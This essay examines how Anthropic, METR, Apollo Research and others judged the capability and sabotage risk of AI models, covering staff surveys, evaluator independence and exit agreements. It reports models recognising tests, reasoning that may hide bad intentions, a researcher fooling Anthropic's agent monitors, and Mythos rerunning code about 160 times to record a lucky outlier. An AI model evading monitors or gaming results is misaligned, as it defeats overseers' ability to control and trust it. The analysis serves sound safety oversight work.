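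Checking a theorem's translation into Lean is much less work than checking its proof. OpenAI released ten results in August 2026 with a file that listed twelve main theorems, where to find each one and which axioms it used. As noze points out, a reader can check the translation by reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The reader must still understand both Lean and the field, and must look up any unusual definitions the statements depend on. The file listed the review status as "agent-reviewed", so human peer review had not yet begun.

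Lean also can't establish that a theorem is new, important or useful to other mathematicians. Tom's Hardware reported that researchers who examined the October manuscripts found some results that others had already proved. Many manuscripts have no Lean version, and OpenAI accepts that some of these may contain errors.

Members of the Lean community have debated whether mathematicians should demand a formal proof for anything an AI writes. In the community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, one participant describes the proposal as an attempt to stop plausible but incorrect proofs from overwhelming the people who vet mathematics. The participant first worried that this would set a double standard, since mathematicians do not demand formal proofs from one another, but on reflection was less sure that this was a good objection.

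## Sixteen employees and a safety judgement at Anthropic

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic needed to know whether its new language model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do the job of an entry-level researcher. Most of its automated tests no longer helped to answer the question, so it relied mainly on the opinions of sixteen employees. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model could do the job, though five had at first answered differently.

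### Why Anthropic asked its staff

Anthropic's safety policy required stronger safeguards for models that reached certain levels of ability. A model reached one of these levels if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. Anthropic feared that such a model could speed up AI development so much that the company's methods of assessing and reducing risk would stop working.

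Anthropic had built tests of the skills such a model would need. A model that failed them was clearly below the threshold, but Opus 4.6 did too well on most of them to be ruled out that way. In one test it made a piece of code run 427 times faster, and Anthropic considered a 300-fold speedup equivalent to 40 hours of an expert's work. High scores did not show that the model could replace a researcher either, because the job involves more than short, well-defined tasks. The decision rested primarily on the staff survey, according to Anthropic's report on the model, the Opus 4.6 *System Card* (2026).

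Anthropic also used the survey to support a broader argument in its February 2026 Risk Report. The company reasoned that if Opus 4.6 could not easily replace entry-level researchers, the model could not fully automate AI research. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, so it concluded there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

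METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, examined this argument as an outside evaluator in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. It agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to show this. METR relied instead on its own tests of Opus 4.6, and on the fact that people had been using the model for months without any credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of science.

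Some of METR's objections would have applied even to a perfect survey. Anthropic had not explained why AI research would be automated before, say, research on biological weapons. METR also pointed out that a model could be dangerous without replacing every researcher. If it did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, AI progress might still accelerate enormously.

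### How eleven became sixteen

Anthropic asked the sixteen employees whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of a long task). Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already replace such a researcher.

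The company then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help, or thinking it had made them only slightly more productive. Anthropic reported that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. In the Risk Report it wrote, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

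One of the five never directly answered the question Anthropic meant to ask. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. In its original review, METR (2026) called this a significant problem with how Anthropic had presented the evidence. It suggested that a more accurate summary would be that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen had put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. METR dropped the objection from an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

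Anthropic may well have been right about what the employee meant, but it had inferred the answer, and readers of the report couldn't distinguish it from the answers people had given. Much the same happens when a rater approves a chatbot's answer that she can't judge, and her guess is averaged with other ratings as if it were a judgement.

The company could probably have reached the same decision without the follow-up. It had set no cut-off in advance, but it expected that many employees across most or all parts of the company would answer yes for a model at the threshold. Five out of sixteen is arguably too few, especially since only two of the five thought the replacement was already possible. Anthropic published the original split in the system card, which shows that about a third of the participants had at first disagreed. Someone who read only the final count of zero would think the participants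 had been unanimous from the start.

### What counted as "unlikely"

The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". METR learned this from the survey questions, which Anthropic shared with it privately.

Suppose all sixteen employees had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. All of them would have ticked "unlikely", and Anthropic could have truthfully reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold, even though there would have been a 40% chance that it did if their estimate was right. The result would have been the same if each of them had put the chance at 0.1%.

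Agreement among sixteen people does not make a 40% risk any safer. They are all judging the same model, so sixteen estimates of 40% still average 40%. An engineer who gives a bridge a 40% chance of collapsing can honestly say she does not believe it will collapse, but nobody should drive across it on that basis.

METR considered this a more serious fault than the small sample or the follow-up conversations. It recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%" or letting people enter any percentage. Otherwise, an employee with serious doubts could answer sincerely and without pressure, and her doubts would still be missing from the result.

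### Checking only the worrying answers

Contacting the five also introduced a bias that does not depend on how anyone behaved in the conversations. Suppose one answer in five came from someone who had misread the question, whichever answer they gave. Among the eleven who answered "unlikely", the expected number of misreadings is

11 × 1/5 = 2.2

Anthropic contacted only the other five, so about two mistaken readings would have remained among the eleven. The chance that all eleven had read the question correctly would be 0.8¹¹, or about 9%.

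Some of these misreadings might not have mattered, but an employee who thought the question was about replacing a senior researcher might have ticked "unlikely" and then changed her answer if someone had explained that it meant an entry-level one. Checking only the worrying answers can lower their number but never raise it. The final count of worrying answers would therefore tend to be too low even if every correction Anthropic made was right.

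Anthropic had a good reason to question people whose answers seemed inconsistent. It could also have checked the eleven for the opposite inconsistency, but it did not describe doing so. The sixteen participants estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, and several thought it had enough "raw power" for entry-level research but lacked the necessary context and tools. Someone who reported eight times the output and still answered "unlikely" would not have contradicted herself, since a tool can make a researcher much faster without being able to replace one, but it would still have been worth asking her what she meant.

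### Pressure or confusion

METR warned that the follow-ups could have biased the result, because employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

METR also criticised the survey's wording. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 is the stricter set of safeguards that Anthropic was trying to rule out. The opening line described employees' answers as "one of our main inputs" to that decision, and the crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought mentioning the survey's purpose was reasonable, but suspected that the wording might have led people to give answers that made the model look less capable.

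Confusion seems the more likely explanation for at least some of the changed answers. Employees had to consider a particular rank of researcher, a three-month deadline, improvements that did not yet exist and a probability of 50% in a single question. The question was easy to misread, and the inconsistent answers suggest that several people did. The five had also given the inconvenient answers on a form that stated its purpose at the top, so the wording evidently did not intimidate them.

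A change of mind "on reflection" is harder to interpret. The employee may have thought about the question more carefully, deferred to a colleague who knew more, or given in to avoid an argument. Only the last would be preference or knowledge falsification. To tell these apart, Anthropic could have explained the threshold to all sixteen and then asked them again anonymously. Even the original survey did not measure private opinion, because Anthropic knew who had given each answer. It also did not report what participants thought their colleagues believed, so the results can't show whether they misjudged one another.

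It is also unclear which answer an employee would feel pressure to give. Someone eager for the release might understate what the model can do, while someone proud of the model or worried about AI risk might overstate it. The published evidence does not show that any of the sixteen hid an opinion.

Elsewhere in the system card, Anthropic acknowledged its uncertainty, describing the case for ruling out the threshold as "more tenuous than for any previous model" and saying it was in a "gray zone". As a precaution, it published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging the company's work. Its policy would have required this report if the model had crossed the threshold.

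### Whether people can judge how much AI helps them

A sincere answer can still be wrong, and METR had evidence from its own research that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, describes a trial from early 2025 in which METR randomly assigned open-source software developers to do some tasks with AI and others without. The developers thought AI had cut the time their tasks took by about 20%, but it had increased it by about 20%.

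The trial is now old, and Kwa attributes part of the error to the developers' inexperience with AI tools, which would not apply to Anthropic's staff. In a later METR survey, people in a wide range of engineering and research jobs reported that AI had roughly doubled their output. METR could not run a randomised trial to check such claims because developers had become too reluctant to work without AI, so it is unclear whether people have become better at judging their own gains.

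The developers in the trial had overestimated AI. If Anthropic's employees made the same mistake, they would have been too quick to say that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher, so their "unlikely" answers would be more reassuring. But the trial tested how well people judged work they had just done, whereas Anthropic asked employees to forecast what the model could do with better tools. METR was especially sceptical that employees who hadn't used a model much could judge how much more it might do with such tools.

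The code-speedup test shows why this is difficult. Opus 4.6 achieved the 427-fold speedup only with an experimental scaffold, more than twice its speedup with the standard one. Anthropic took this as a sign that current tools might be limiting the model. An employee who had used only the standard tools would have had little basis for guessing how large the improvement could be, and nobody could check a prediction about the next three months.

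The choice of participants made this harder. Anthropic's earlier staff surveys, including one in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, had focused on the heaviest users of its models, who would know them best but might do work that was unusually easy to automate. For Opus 4.6, the company deliberately included people from general research and maintenance roles. It acknowledged that it is hard to have an informed opinion of a model without using it extensively, and wanted to survey more people in future.

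### Eighteen employees and no follow-up

In April 2026 Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that it released only to selected partners. This time it surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the participants, as had happened with Opus 4.6, but it did not hold those discussions.

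In the headline results, worrying answers rose from none out of 16 to five out of 18, but in the original answers they hardly changed, from five out of 16 to five out of 18. Neither comparison is good evidence about the models, since the samples were tiny and Anthropic did not select them at random. But a company can't follow a trend if it corrects the answers in one survey and not in the next.

The answers also mattered less than before, because Anthropic had changed its policy. A model now crossed the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Even if all 18 had said that Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher, that would not have shown that it could replace senior researchers.

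Anthropic based its decision that Mythos Preview fell short mainly on its experience of using the model. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety policy, made a qualitative judgement after talking to employees and watching how research was going. The company called this an informed decision but admitted that its basis was difficult to make clear to outsiders. It was less confident in this conclusion than in its conclusion about any earlier model.

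Anthropic described several of the model's failures to give readers some idea of the basis for its judgement. A user found four factual errors in a tutorial the model had written, although he had asked it to check its facts. Another time, the model reran the same code about 160 times to get a lucky measurement and recorded an outlier as a new best. These examples are more informative than an assurance alone, but the company chose them to illustrate the model's weaknesses, so they can't show how often it did as well as a researcher.

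Employees had also made several early claims that Mythos Preview had produced a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic investigated each claim and found that the contribution was smaller than people first thought, or different. Sometimes the model had carried out an approach a person had specified. As with the survey, the company checked claims that made the model look capable but did not report looking for contributions that people had overlooked. It acknowledged that this focus introduced some selection bias.

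### A fourfold increase in productivity

Anthropic also asked technical staff how much Mythos Preview had increased their productivity compared with having no AI, and the average estimate was about fourfold. In the Opus 4.6 survey, the median estimate had been twofold. The company took the new figure seriously and said it was consistent with its own experience of the model, but argued that it did not imply a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and Anthropic estimated that a doubling would require productivity gains about ten times larger than its employees reported.

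In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research questioned both the figure and the argument. He complained that Anthropic had not explained what it meant by productivity, how it had worded the question or how long people had spent answering it. On a literal reading, a fourfold increase would mean AI was as useful to Anthropic as having every employee think, write, code and hold meetings four times faster. Greenblatt thought this very unlikely and guessed, with low confidence, that the true figure was about 1.55 times.

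The same employee could honestly give very different numbers depending on the question. Suppose she spends a day using AI to build a chart that would have taken her two weeks by hand. She might say AI made her ten times faster on that task. But if she would never have bothered to make the chart without AI, the chart may have added little to her research.

Greenblatt also thought that Anthropic employees who had considered the question carefully would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. This is an outsider's impression of what unnamed people believe, so it doesn't establish a gap between public and private opinion. If he is right, the survey may simply have recorded quick answers to an ambiguous question. He wanted the company to publish its questions and its leaders' estimates, and ideally to let a third party interview the staff.

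Anthropic later gave more detail in *When AI builds itself*, which describes a March 2026 poll of 130 employees from across its research teams. The median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That last condition should exclude the chart in the example. Anthropic considered the overall claim plausible but expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and METR's research had shown that developers can overestimate such gains.

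Anthropic had published more about the poll's methods in the system card for its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, although thezvi points out in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that the extended survey in that card was about Mythos. Anthropic has been more open about at least one other survey, in which it asked 132 of its engineers and researchers how they used its models. It published the questions and explained that it had recruited people through internal channels and direct approaches.

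Kwa tried to estimate the gain from what employees produced instead of what they believed. Anthropic had reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI tools took over much of the coding. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic model puts the increase in their total output at

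8^0.5 = 2.83

This assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before. METR's developers wrote more code for each task when they used AI, perhaps 1.83 times as much, though the estimate is very uncertain. Adjusting for that gives roughly a twofold gain. Kwa settled on 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate, but some of his colleagues at METR disagree. His method also relies partly on opinion, since he chose the figure of one half largely by asking people what seemed reasonable.

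The estimates can be compared with Greenblatt's formula for the pace of AI progress. If AI speeds up employees by a factor L and computing power stays the same, the pace is multiplied by

(2/3) × L^0.55 + 1/3

The last third represents progress from larger training runs, which faster employees do not affect.

| Speedup of employees (L) | Where the figure comes from | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
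| 1.55 | Greenblatt's guess | 1.2 times |
| 2.5 | Kwa's estimate, from coding alone | 1.4 times |
| 4 | Anthropic's survey, read literally | 1.8 times |
| 5.3 | What a doubling requires under this formula | 2.0 times |
| 40 | Roughly what Anthropic said a doubling requires | 5.4 times |

Under this formula, a literal fourfold gain would bring Anthropic close to the doubling that its policy treats as dangerous, though by the company's own estimate it would still be far from it. Greenblatt is unsure of the constants, and the formula may not hold for a number as large as 40. Even so, the disagreement shows that the survey could settle little. Anthropic had not published the calculation it used to draw a reassuring conclusion from its employees' answers, so outsiders could not check that calculation even if they accepted every answer.

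### Day-to-day experience in place of a survey

Anthropic did not repeat the whole exercise for models it considered no stronger than its best. In May 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance the frontier of what the company's models could do. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gave no count of employees' answers in its section on AI research. The main reason for concluding that the model had not reached the threshold was again that staff had used it extensively and it did "not seem close" to replacing them, especially senior staff.

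The company also cited internal measures, including estimates of productivity and records of how employees used its models. It said these showed a meaningful acceleration but no sustained doubling caused by AI. Employees also had not adopted Opus 5 as Anthropic would expect if the model were a major advance for research. Anthropic published only some of these measures, for competitive reasons.

Usage records have an advantage over opinions because people can't easily use them to flatter or reassure anyone. But dropping the count of answers also removed evidence that outsiders could examine. METR could question the claim about Opus 4.6 because Anthropic had published the split of eleven, three and two and shared the questions. When a company reports only that a model does not seem close to replacing its researchers, readers can't tell whether all the staff agreed or a third disagreed.

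In August 2026 Anthropic again judged that the pace of progress had not doubled. According to SiliconANGLE, the company added that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

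## Outside evaluators who work on the developer's terms

METR could criticise the wording of Anthropic's staff survey only because the company had shown it the questions, and Anthropic had the right to stop METR from publishing the criticism. Outside evaluators often work under conditions like these. The developer decides which version of a model they can use, for how long, and which internal documents they can read. It may also control what they publish, and it chooses whom to invite next time. An evaluator can still be honest, but readers need to know the conditions it worked under to judge how much its opinion is worth.

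### The terms of METR's 2026 review

On 6 March, METR began reviewing the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic gave a small team at METR a private supplement containing the survey questions, details of the follow-up conversations, an internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring for signs of faster AI research. The team could discuss this material with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. METR sent the company a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two versions of the finished review on 27 April, and published them in May.

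METR and Anthropic had a mutual nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic reviewed the text before publication. METR says the review was mainly meant to let Anthropic remove sensitive information, and that METR could have told readers if it had. Anthropic removed nothing, but it also had a general right to veto publication because the process was still a pilot. METR wants to limit Anthropic's control to redactions in future.

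The lack of redactions doesn't show whether METR wrote more gently because it knew Anthropic could block the review. Nothing in the review suggests that it did, since METR called the company's evidence inadequate. Still, only an anonymous survey of METR's staff could show whether their private opinions differed from the published review.

The original review covers the Risk Report as it stood on 27 April. The updated review takes account of corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make, so it drops the objection that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a no. It also drops a smaller objection about wording. Employees were asked what the model could do with "modest" improvements to its scaffolding, but the Risk Report left out "modest", which made their answers sound slightly more reassuring than they were.

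METR recommends the original version of its review. In the updated version, METR finds no fault with how Anthropic presented its evidence, but that version assesses a document Anthropic had not yet published. Because METR released both versions and listed the differences, readers can see which mistakes it had found. METR (2026) had done much the same in March, when it reviewed two drafts of Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work.

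### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the argument

In its updated review, METR rated each of the Risk Report's main claims in three ways. It asked whether Anthropic's reasoning supported the claim, whether the company had explained its evidence clearly and fully enough, and whether METR itself believed the claim, using evidence from any source.

| Anthropic's claim (shortened) | Reasoning | Information | METR's own view |
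|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk from automated research low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
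| The risk would still be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |
| Anthropic must write fuller reports if it becomes less confident about the model's limits | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |

On a form with only "yes" and "no" boxes, METR would have had to tick "yes" and hide its low opinion of the argument, or tick "no" and imply that it thought the model was dangerous.

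METR writes that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only the Risk Report to rely on. Part of the outside evidence that persuaded it was the model's uneventful record in public use, which did not exist when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February. An evaluator giving an opinion on release day would have had less reason to agree. By the time the review came out, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the review does not cover.

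"Significant issues" is a harsher rating of the argument than it sounds, because the ratings for reasoning and agreement are less separate than the table suggests. METR calls a problem "critical" only if it would make METR significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion. Once other evidence had persuaded METR that the conclusion was true, even a very weak argument for it could hardly receive that rating. METR says that without this evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and might have called some of the problems critical if the answers had not reassured it.

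METR also said that it had not deeply investigated whether AI research would be automated before biology or cybersecurity, because it lacked expertise in those fields. It added that it had not assessed whether Anthropic was right to keep its internal tests and monitoring results out of the public report.

### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic had first tried this kind of review the previous year. Anthropic (2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 posed a "very low, but not completely negligible" sabotage risk, which is the risk that a model acting on its own, against its developers' intentions, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. The company asked METR and its own Alignment Stress-Testing team to review the argument. Little depended on the result, because Anthropic had already decided that Opus 4 was below the threshold at which its policy would require such a report.

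METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR tried to find out what it had not been told. It sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny, including that Anthropic had not withheld anything researchers would consider essential for judging the most the model might be able to do. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers so that they could notice any mistakes.

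The checklist exposed at least one mistake. Opus 4 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and researchers read this text for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises the model for writing down such intentions, it may learn to leave them out, and innocent-looking reasoning becomes weaker evidence that the model has no bad intentions. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

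METR could not check many of the other answers as thoroughly. Anthropic shared estimates of how much more computing went into Opus 4 than into earlier models, but METR couldn't directly verify them. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic invited volunteers on Slack and let METR contact other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person when it published the review. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies between that employee's beliefs and the company's answers. METR couldn't publish the answers, so readers must rely on its account of them, though METR had partly taken them on trust.

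The public can see only part of what METR's review achieved. An earlier draft listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems before publication, although some issues in the final version were new. Readers can learn how many problems METR had raised, but not what most of the missing ones were.

Both sets of reviewers accepted the conclusion. METR's main objection was that Opus 4 might be able to recognise a test, or pursue a bad aim, without putting the thought into words. This made METR less confident in Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour, but it still considered the risk low because the model had limited abilities and resembled earlier ones. Anthropic wrote that the report's authors largely agreed with both reviews but did not endorse every concern. They thought more time and discussion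 could have resolved some disagreements, but chose not to delay publication.

Anthropic read METR's text before publication and changed nothing, as in 2026. METR describes an informal understanding that the company would check the text for confidential information but that METR's conclusions about safety would not need its approval. In the later review, METR describes Anthropic as having a general right of veto. Anthropic may have gained more power over the text by then, or METR may have described the terms more precisely.

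In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, an Anthropic researcher describes METR as an independent nonprofit with "no financial relationship" with the company. The internal team had the same information but worked for the company whose report it was judging. METR still depended on Anthropic for access, and it needed Anthropic's permission to ask another evaluator, Apollo Research, what it had seen when it tested an early version of Opus 4. Anthropic invited METR back after its criticisms in 2025, which is mildly reassuring, though METR had accepted the main conclusion.

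### A test without a verdict

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, received an early version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Anthropic had published its report on the model by 6 February. In it, Anthropic says that the work with Apollo "did not yield conclusive results" and includes a statement that Apollo co-wrote and endorsed.

Apollo found no instances of egregious misalignment in its preliminary tests. But the model's reasoning often included statements that it was being evaluated, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo believed it would need substantial further experiments to learn much, and that these would take significant time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment, and the statement says that its testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model.

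Suppose a safe model would pass a test 99% of the time, and a dangerous model that recognises the test would pass it 98% of the time. Passing then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by

0.99 / 0.98 = 1.01

which is hardly any change. If the dangerous model did not recognise the test and passed only half the time, the same result would almost double the odds.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, faced the same difficulty with Opus 4.6 and chose to report its results. It spent three working days testing whether the model would sabotage AI safety research and found no cases of sabotage. The model mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier Claude models. But when shown one simulated and one real conversation, it correctly identified the test 80% of the time, more often than either earlier model. The institute warned that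 the model might still sabotage research very rarely, or only when confident that it wouldn't be caught.

The model mentioned evaluation often in Apollo's tests but seldom in the institute's. The two evaluators used different tests and may have used different versions of the model, which could explain the discrepancy. Both were candid about how little their work could show. The institute's finding is easier to misuse, since someone could quote "no instances of research sabotage" without the warnings. Apollo prevents this by telling readers to draw no conclusion, much as a financial auditor can decline to give an opinion on a company's accounts.

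A critic complains in *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* that Anthropic treated Apollo's decision as a "non-event" and buried it. Anthropic didn't conceal Apollo's statement, which has its own heading in the report next to the institute's findings. But it appears on page 119 of more than 200, and Anthropic released the model anyway. The statement mentions no pressure from Anthropic, and the reason it gives, a shortage of time, is enough to explain the decision.

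### What a reader can infer from silence

Apollo explained why it had no opinion, but when no outside review appears, a reader can't tell whether the developer never asked for one, the evaluator ran out of time, or the developer vetoed the result.

Imagine that developers publish 200 risk reports and commission outside reviews of 100 of them. Eighty of the reviews are favourable and 20 are critical. The developers veto ten of the critical ones, and four of the favourable ones never appear because the evaluators didn't finish them. That leaves 114 reports without a published review. If a reader picks one of these and doesn't know whether anyone started a review, the chance that there is a suppressed critical one is

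10 / 114 = 9%

If the reader knows that an evaluator did start a review, only 14 reports fit the description, and the chance is

10 / 14 = 71%

These numbers are invented, and there is no evidence that Anthropic has ever vetoed a review. But they show why it mattered that METR's terms also allowed it to say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing Anthropic's Risk Report. If the review had not appeared, people could have asked why. A developer that can veto a review and also keep its existence secret can suppress criticism much more easily.

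Sometimes nobody has asked for a review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the authority to request an external review of the company's August 2026 Risk Report. According to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not done so, and he thinks it should at least do so next time. The lack of a review is not evidence about the report's accuracy, but it leaves readers without an outside opinion to compare with the company's own.

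### Several endorsements from one source

When several evaluators do speak, they may all be relying on the same information. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, tested whether people notice this. In each experiment, 240 Americans read short texts and rated how far they agreed with a claim, from 0 to 100. Some read one text for the claim and one against it. The others read four texts for it and one against. For half of them, the four favourable texts each cited a different source, and for the rest, all four cited the same one.

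The table gives the average number of points by which four favourable texts raised agreement, compared with only one.

| What people read about | Four texts, four sources | Four texts, one source |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's economy, in news articles | 15 | 13 |
| A Swedish tax policy, in student essays | 12 | 11 |
| Japan's economy, with a question about the sources first | 14 | 11 |
| A bear on a school campus, in news articles | 23 | 4 |

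For the economic claims, four texts that repeated one expert were almost as persuasive as four that cited different experts. People could usually pick the sources out of a list afterwards, so they hadn't just overlooked them. In a further experiment, half the participants said beforehand that articles with separate sources were more believable. Their ratings still did not differ significantly between texts that shared a source and texts with separate sources, but there were only about 40 of these participants in each group, too few to rule out a modest difference.

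The bear case was an exception, as people largely ignored the repetition when only one student had seen the bear. Yousif and colleagues suggest that the illusion is strongest for claims that are relatively unknowable. An economic forecast requires expertise and judgement, while seeing a bear does not. Claims about an AI model's safety are much more like the forecast, so readers may be especially likely to give repeated endorsements too much weight.

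Counting the repetition can be reasonable, because a reader might assume that four journalists each checked the expert's credentials, or that they all chose this expert because the argument was good. The student essays were meant to make the first assumption less plausible, since students could not have verified what the economists said, but the essays don't rule out the second.

Later studies have had mixed results. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues showed people up to ten mock social media posts supporting genetically modified crops. At first, posts that quoted one expert were about as persuasive as posts that quoted several. As the number of posts grew, people became more confident only if the posts quoted different experts. A second experiment, with posts against the crops, found a similar pattern. Connor Desai and colleagues also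 describe a study in which only 23% of participants consistently gave more weight to independent sources.

Few evaluators assess any one AI model, so readers will usually see only a few endorsements. In these experiments, people distinguished least between repetition and independent agreement when there were few endorsements. None of the experiments used evaluators' reports or expert readers, though, and a company's board or a regulator might be more careful.

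After the 2025 pilot, a reader could count three endorsements of the claim that sabotage risk was very low: Anthropic's report, the internal team's review and METR's review. If three independent bodies each had a 10% chance of missing a serious danger, the chance that all three would miss it would be

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

But if all three relied on the same internal documents, and there was a 10% chance that those documents would mislead anyone who read them, the chance that all three were wrong would be at least 10%. For example, if METR had accepted Anthropic's first answer about its training, all three might have rested partly on the same mistake.

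However, METR checked Anthropic's reasoning in its reviews, and it had measured for itself how long a task the company's models could complete. In 2026 it agreed with Anthropic mainly because of evidence that had not come from the staff survey. By contrast, Anthropic's system card and Risk Report both cited the same sixteen employees, so reading both adds little to reading one. To judge how much several endorsements are worth together, a reader has to find out which evidence each evaluator obtained for itself.

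### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator can obtain its own evidence by working inside the developer. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks at Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher posed as a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the notes and brainstorming behind the attack. METR concluded that current models would find the monitors very hard to disable or fool.

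This is better evidence than a developer's assurance that its monitors work, because an outsider tried to defeat them. METR also published the unflattering part of the result. The conclusion about current models still assumes that they write down their plans where a monitor can read them, and METR had questioned a similar assumption in 2025. An embedded evaluator also works beside the people whose systems it tests and needs the company's permission to be there, so embedding can increase its knowledge without making it less dependent on the company.

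METR has also begun to write its own assessments instead of only reviewing those of developers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part in the pilot. METR states at the top of the report that, except where noted, no additional redacted information from any of the companies was important to its conclusions. Readers can't see the redacted information, but they know that METR has seen it and doesn't think it would change the result.

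## Laboratory employees who stayed silent or spoke out

METR could tell readers that it was reviewing Anthropic's report and on what terms, but until May 2024, people who left OpenAI could not reveal that they had promised to keep quiet. They had to either never criticise the company or risk losing equity that could be worth millions of dollars. Outsiders who saw that former employees rarely complained couldn't tell whether these people were content or had signed away the right to object.

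### What criticising OpenAI could cost

The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed OpenAI's exit agreements in Vox, days after two prominent safety researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her as writing that the agreement forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the agreement existed violated it. Those who refused to sign could reportedly lose their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024) calls this provision severe and fairly uncommon in Silicon Valley.

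Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he had not known about the provision and that the company had never enforced it, according to Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* then described leaked documents signed by Altman and other executives, which it said suggested that he did know. The signatures do not prove this, because executives may sign documents without reading every clause. OpenAI said it would not take equity from people who refused to sign, and Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency* reports that the company says it has reversed the policy.

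The threat of losing equity could deter people even if OpenAI never carried it out, because someone leaving in 2023 could not have known that she would keep hers. But nobody can tell from the agreements what former employees would have said without them, since people with no complaints had every reason to sign. The agreements banned criticism of any kind, so the complaints they suppressed may have been about pay or management as well as safety. They may also have misled current employees, because someone who doubted a safety claim and saw colleagues leave without criticizing it could easily have concluded that hardly anyone shared her doubts.

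In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including everyone who still worked at OpenAI. The signers asked AI companies to drop agreements that ban criticism about risks, let staff report concerns anonymously and support open criticism. They also wanted protection for people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, according to SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024).

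### The staff letter of November 2023

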